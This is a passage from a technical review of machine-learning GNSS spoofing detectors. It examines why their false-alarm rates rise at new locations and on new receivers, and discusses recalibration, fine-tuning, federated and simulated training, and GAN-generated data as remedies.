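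The conventional detector did worst of all the models, even though it checks the same relationship as the researchers' network. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation that the network copes with new attacks because it "just checks the physics". The rule may be useful only when combined with what the network learns from its training data, or the conventional detector's threshold may have been unsuitable. Training the same CNN with the disagreement as an extra input, but without the physics penalty, would show how much the penalty itself contributes.

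The ten unseen scenarios may not have included anything as subtle as DS-7. Their power advantages range from 0.4 to 10 dB, and they cover stationary and moving receivers and both false times and false positions. This description fits DS-2 to DS-6 and their five OAKBAT counterparts, ten in all. If those were the scenarios, most had a close equivalent in the other collection, and an attack would be less new to the detector if its equivalent was in the training data.

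The rule also has limits. It describes how the code and carrier of an undisturbed signal behave, but a counterfeit signal can follow it too. Authentic signals can break the rule when buildings reflect them, because reflections disturb the code measurement much more than the carrier measurement. The published summary gives no false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how often this happens. The researchers also plan further work on receivers that are switched on during an attack, so have no authentic measurements to start from.

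All the cross-tests on TEXBAT use attacks that date from 2012 to 2015, so none were designed to evade today's detectors. An attacker today could design one that does, and in experiments, deliberately altered inputs have lowered the accuracy of ADS-B anomaly detectors.

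## Why detectors lose accuracy in new places and on new receivers

A detector that reliably recognises an attack can become unreliable in another city or on another receiver. Even if the spoofed signals are the same, the authentic signals differ from those in the training data, a change called distribution shift. The detector then usually raises more false alarms because it classifies unfamiliar authentic signals as spoofed.

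### What changes when the attack stays the same

The satellites in view depend on the place and the time of day, and so do the pseudoranges and Doppler shifts that a receiver measures. A network trained on the raw values, like the hybrid autoencoder of Enan and colleagues, partly learns where and when someone made the recording. The networks in *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* receive the second difference of each pseudorange instead:

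ρₖ − 2ρₖ₋₁ + ρₖ₋₂

This value is zero when the pseudorange grows at a steady rate, such as 500 metres a second, wherever the satellite is. Otherwise it mainly reflects acceleration, so a false jump in position stands out, but hard braking can also produce a large value.

Buildings and hills hide part of the sky. The phone-based detector in *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* summarises signal strength and Doppler shift across all satellites by their mean, median, minimum and maximum. A narrow range is suspicious because counterfeit signals tend to resemble one another more than authentic signals from different satellites do. But in a street where only a few satellites are in view, authentic signals may also look unusually alike.

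Reflections distort the correlation peak much as a counterfeit signal does. The ratio metric that Iqbal and colleagues use is 1 for a clean peak, and an equally strong counterfeit 0.2 chips away raises it to 1.11. Suppose an authentic signal arrives with a reflection that has half its amplitude and has travelled 59 metres (0.2 chips) further. If the two are in phase, the receiver settles 0.07 chips late, where the early and late outputs are each 0.75 and the central output is 1.37. The metric is then 1.10, almost the same as for the counterfeit.

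Training on reflections helps, but it can also make a detector more likely to miss spoofing. The detector in *Spotr* fits a normal distribution to a receiver's correlator outputs, without a neural network. When the researchers trained it on TEXBAT recordings from a car driven through a city and tested it on recordings from a stationary receiver, it missed 5.2% of the spoofed samples, even after averaging 1,000 samples for each decision. They conclude that authentic reflections can be confused with spoofing unless the training takes them into account.

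A receiver's automatic gain control adjusts the amplification of the incoming signal, and a sudden drop in gain can indicate a strong counterfeit signal. But the scale of this measurement depends on the hardware, and *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* warns that its behaviour on Android phones is opaque and varies between devices. A threshold that suits one phone model may be meaningless on another. Phone apps also can't access the correlator outputs that many detectors need, so a detector built for a laboratory receiver may not run on a phone.

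The tests in *Spotr* allow a rough comparison of the effects of location and hardware. A model trained in Blacksburg, Virginia, separated authentic from spoofed signals perfectly in Missouri and accepted authentic signals recorded in Arlington a year later. On TEXBAT, which comes from a different receiver, the model gave every authentic signal a score of zero, the most suspicious value possible. *Spotr* recommends training each unit on authentic signals before use, since even identical receivers can differ. However, the size of the correlator outputs also depends on gain and recording settings, so a difference in scale alone could have caused the failure on TEXBAT.

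Ordinary interference can cause false alarms too. A strong transmitter near the GNSS band lowers the receiver's gain, as a powerful counterfeit would.

Many spoofing detectors for vehicles compare the movement calculated from GNSS with the movement that onboard sensors measure. Even without spoofing, the two differ by an amount that depends on the driving, the sensors and the quality of reception.

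### A vehicle detector at a second location

In August 2026 Sabir and colleagues tested their vehicle classifier at a location absent from its training data. At each step the detector computes a residual:

r = Δp_GNSS − Δp_motion

Δp_GNSS is the vehicle's change in position according to GNSS, and Δp_motion is the change according to its own sensors. The detector scales the residual by its normal variability, estimated from authentic reference data, and tracks the result over ten steps.

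Trees partly blocked reception at the second location. It was only about four miles from the first, in Tucson, Arizona, and the vehicle was the same small robotic truck, so the test involved a new place but not a new receiver. The researchers changed neither the network nor the threshold. They did the same with four standard networks, including a GRU, which is a simpler form of LSTM:

| Network | False alarms, original data | False alarms, new location | Missed, new location | ROC-AUC, new location |
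|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabir and colleagues' detector | 0.86% | 12.60% | 0.06% | 0.99987 |
| LSTM | 1.07% | 10.51% | 0.18% | 0.99957 |
| GRU | 1.04% | 13.12% | 0.06% | 0.99978 |
| Convolutional network | 1.05% | 9.04% | 0.00% | 0.99996 |
| Transformer | 1.04% | 9.10% | 0.12% | 0.99966 |

Based on the published rates, the researchers' own detector missed one of about 1,670 spoofed samples and wrongly flagged about 650 of 5,170 authentic ones. It had the lowest false-alarm rate on the original data but the second-highest at the new location. All five networks lost accuracy in the same way, so the cause is probably the data rather than the design of any one network. Sabir and colleagues also attribute the loss mainly to the detector's response to authentic signals.

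The authentic and spoofed data at the new location came from separate recording sessions, so differences between the sessions may explain part of the near-perfect ROC-AUC.

### How a good ranking can coexist with false alarms

ROC-AUC compares the scores of authentic and spoofed samples within one test set, so it doesn't measure how far those scores have shifted from the ones at the original location. If every score rises by the same amount, ROC-AUC stays the same, but many authentic samples may now exceed the old threshold.

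Poorer reception alone could produce figures like those of Sabir and colleagues. Consider a simpler detector whose score is the squared length of the scaled residual. If the residual's two components are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 9.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If trees then make the authentic residuals larger by a factor k, the false-alarm rate f becomes

f_new = f^(1/k²)

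With residuals 50% larger, 1% becomes 13%. The table assumes that every spoofed sample has a score of 40:

| | Original location | New location, old threshold | New location, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 9.2 | 9.2 | 20.7 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 13% | 1% |
| Detection probability | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ROC-AUC | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Only about one in 7,000 authentic samples at the new location scores above 40, so the ranking remains almost perfect, but the old threshold is too low there.

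### What recalibration requires

Setting a new threshold requires recordings made at the new location while no one is spoofing. *Spotr* protects its training data by recording at known positions, where a false position would be obvious. In a region with frequent interference, such as the Baltic, a clean period may be hard to find, and a threshold set during an attack could make the detector accept that attack as normal.

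The recordings also need to be varied. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 independent authentic samples, its false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But consecutive samples from one drive are far from independent, so reaching that confidence takes many drives at different times and on different streets.

Checking that the detector still catches attacks is harder, because users generally can't broadcast counterfeit signals at the new location. They can alter recorded positions instead. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a detector that uses camera images and motion sensors to check a car's GNSS track. Its developers recorded separate validation drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and added the attacks afterwards. Such a test can measure false alarms in a new place because the unaltered data are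 real, even though the attacks are artificial.

Choosing a better threshold doesn't always require local data. In a September follow-up, *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) presented a new network and used validation data from the original recordings to choose both the threshold and the number of consecutive flags needed for an alarm. At the second location, the false-alarm rate was 1.3%, about a tenth of the August detector's, even though the ROC-AUC was lower, at 0.990. Because the network had also changed, the threshold may not account for all of the improvement.

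The new detector missed more attacks. At the second location, it missed 4.6% of the spoofed samples and confirmed only three of the four attacks. On a third recording, of a single continuous drive, its false-alarm rate was 12.7%, compared with 3.2% for the August detector. The vehicle's conventional filter, which combines GNSS with inertial sensors, detected both attacks in that drive without a false alarm. Sabir and colleagues acknowledge that a new vehicle, sensor or environment may require recalibration.

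The follow-up also shows that a score on familiar data can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. A simpler version of the network had almost the same F1 score as the full version on the original data (0.912 compared with 0.914), but its false-alarm rate at the second location was 18%.

### More varied training compared with preprocessing

Sometimes no threshold would help, because the detector's scores no longer rank spoofed and genuine signals correctly. Guo, Zhang and colleagues observed this in *IriSig-Spoof* (2026) with signals from Iridium, a constellation of 66 communications satellites. Iridium is not a GNSS, so the results may not carry over to GPS or Galileo. But the experiment isolates the effect of the surroundings unusually well, because the researchers used the same spoofing transmitter and receiver hardware in an office, an atrium and outdoors.

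Researchers trained an ordinary CNN classifier on authentic signals and on counterfeits from one, two or three settings: an office with a clear line to the transmitter, an office with an obstructed line, and a corridor. The total number of training samples stayed the same. With one or two settings, the detector was nearly perfect on matching test data, but its ROC-AUC fell below 0.5 in several settings absent from its training data, meaning it usually rated counterfeits there as more authentic than real satellite signals. With all three, ROC-AUC was consistently high, even in an atrium and outdoors.

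Guo and colleagues suspect that the narrowly trained detectors relied on shortcuts such as signal strength, obstruction and reflections. For example, a network that had learned to associate counterfeits with strong signals might accept a weak counterfeit from 50 metres away. The researchers also tried preprocessing the signals to equalise their amplitude and correct their frequency and phase. Detectors trained on one or two settings still had the problem, whereas adding the third setting helped with or without preprocessing. Since preprocessing removes differences in overall strength, the network probably relied on other features too.

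The researchers added the settings in a fixed order, so the corridor recordings may have been particularly useful, regardless of whether variety helps in general. Three settings from one office area are also a small sample of the places where a receiver might operate.

Preprocessing did help over time. In a separate test, a network learned to identify individual Iridium satellites from seven days of signals and was tested on signals from the following 25 days. Its average accuracy was 97.8% with preprocessing and 90.8% without. A third version also trained on artificially varied signals and with a domain-adversarial objective, which discourages a network from using features that reveal the recording conditions. As in GAN training, two parts of the system work against each other. This version was less accurate than the one with preprocessing alone, at 95.1%, but the test doesn't show which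 of the two additions caused the drop.

Guo and colleagues also tested a detector trained only on authentic signals. Its ROC-AUC was close to 0.97 in all eight test settings, without the reversals seen in the classifier. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected only 52% to 59% of the counterfeit signals. The researchers had set its normal threshold to reject 5% of authentic validation signals, and it rejected 5.5% of authentic signals on a later day. The threshold may have held up because the site and the receiver had not changed. The dataset contains only one spoofing radio and one main receiver set-up, so we can't tell from it how the detector would perform with others.

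### Local fine-tuning and shared training

Another remedy is to train a network on a large collection of recordings and then fine-tune it with a small amount of local data. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Scenario GNSS Spoofing Detection Method Based on Transfer Learning*, did this with a Transformer. Using 5% of the labelled data from a new domain, they improved accuracy by up to 10.54% and reduced training time by 75.6%. When spoofing and reflections occurred together, the detection rate was 99.75% and the false-alarm rate was 0.03%.

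These results suggest that a network can learn to tell reflections from spoofing if its training data contain both. But "up to" describes the best case. The method also needs labelled data from the new domain, as does the meta-learning approach of Marata and colleagues.

*Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* describes a way to train a detector without manual labels. Software on each phone compares the GNSS position with Wi-Fi and mobile-network positions and motion-sensor data, and uses the disagreement as a training label. Each phone trains its own LSTM and sends only its parameters to a server, which averages them into a shared model. The shared model can therefore learn from varied data on many phones without revealing where their owners have been.

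The researchers tested this with real spoofing at Jammertest 2024, a Norwegian test event, and report that the detector generalised well to other phones and drives. But all six phones were in the same small area, so the test covers new devices better than new places. Recordings from more phones are becoming available, and *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* comes with what its authors believe is the first open dataset of several smartphones exposed to spoofing over the air.

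### Simulated attacks around the world

Simulation can provide far more locations than any recording campaign. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* generated over 67,000 training sequences in which an aircraft lands at a random place on Earth, from a random direction and sometimes with satellites missing. The best network had a 0.16% error rate on 1,000 further sequences from the same simulator.

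That figure counts errors as a share of all samples. About 22% of the test signal was spoofed, so the network missed roughly 0.5% of the spoofed samples and flagged 0.06% of the authentic ones. Its error rate was 0.03% on attacks that start with a sudden jump and 0.31% on attacks that shift the position gradually.

Random locations add limited variety to the simulated data. The simulated pseudorange consists of the distance to the satellite, the receiver's clock error and two kinds of random noise, whose strength depends on the satellite's height above the horizon. Moving the aircraft from Norway to Brazil changes the arrangement of the satellites, but it does not add another antenna, a noisy transmitter nearby or reflections from local buildings. The 0.16% result therefore shows that the network can handle different satellite positions in simulation. The researchers say that real-world use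 needs further investigation.

A simulator could include reflections and differences between receivers, but someone would have to model them realistically. A detector trained without these effects can raise false alarms, as did the VAE that Iqbal and colleagues trained on simulated routes.

### Whether GANs can supply new environments

A GAN might seem to offer a cheaper source of variety, but its generator learns to imitate the training recordings. If these come from n environments, a successful generator approximates a mixture of them:

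p_generated(x) ≈ w₁·p₁(x) + … + wₙ·pₙ(x)

Here pᵢ is the distribution of signals in environment i, and wᵢ is that environment's share of the training data. An unrecorded environment has no term in this sum. The generator may produce signals like those found there, by chance or by blending signals from recorded environments, but nothing in its training makes them realistic.

Generated data can fill gaps between recorded conditions. Heublein, Kocher and colleagues (2025), in *VAE-based Feature Disentanglement for Data Augmentation and Compression*, demonstrated this for GNSS jamming, not spoofing. They encoded two spectrograms with different jamming powers as codes z₁ and z₂ and decoded a mixture of the two:

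z = (1 − α)·z₁ + α·z₂

Varying α from 0 to 1 generates spectrograms at power levels between the recorded ones. A classifier trained only on the recorded levels could predict only those levels. After training with the generated spectrograms, it also recognised intermediate levels, though it sometimes confused neighbouring ones.

The generator in that test was a FactorVAE, a VAE trained to make the features in its code vary independently. Heublein and colleagues also tried a hybrid of a conditional VAE and a GAN. The hybrid interpolated smoothly between jamming powers and between distances from the jammer but did poorly with bandwidths, and they found the FactorVAE better for producing training data. They did not test whether either model improved accuracy at a site that was not in the recordings.

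No published study appears to have trained a GAN-based spoofing detector on GNSS signals in one place and then measured its false-alarm rate in another with the same threshold, or to have tested one on a different receiver from the one used in training. The published tests of GANSAT and of Li and colleagues' acquisition-stage GAN used only data from the set-up that supplied the training data, as did the DS-7 tests of Iqbal and colleagues' VAE-GAN. GAN detectors for ADS-B also lack a clear test of this kind, and most ADS-B data come from a few regions.

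A direct test would need recordings from several sites and receivers, with one site and one receiver held out. Researchers could train one version of the detector on the remaining recordings alone, a second with GAN-generated samples added, and a third with an equal number of slightly altered copies of the real recordings added. They would then compare false-alarm rates and detection probabilities on the held-out data. The altered copies are an important control because *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* found that such copies alone improved accuracy on a different dataset. A fourth version, trained with real recordings from one additional site, would show whether generated data can replace recording at a new site.
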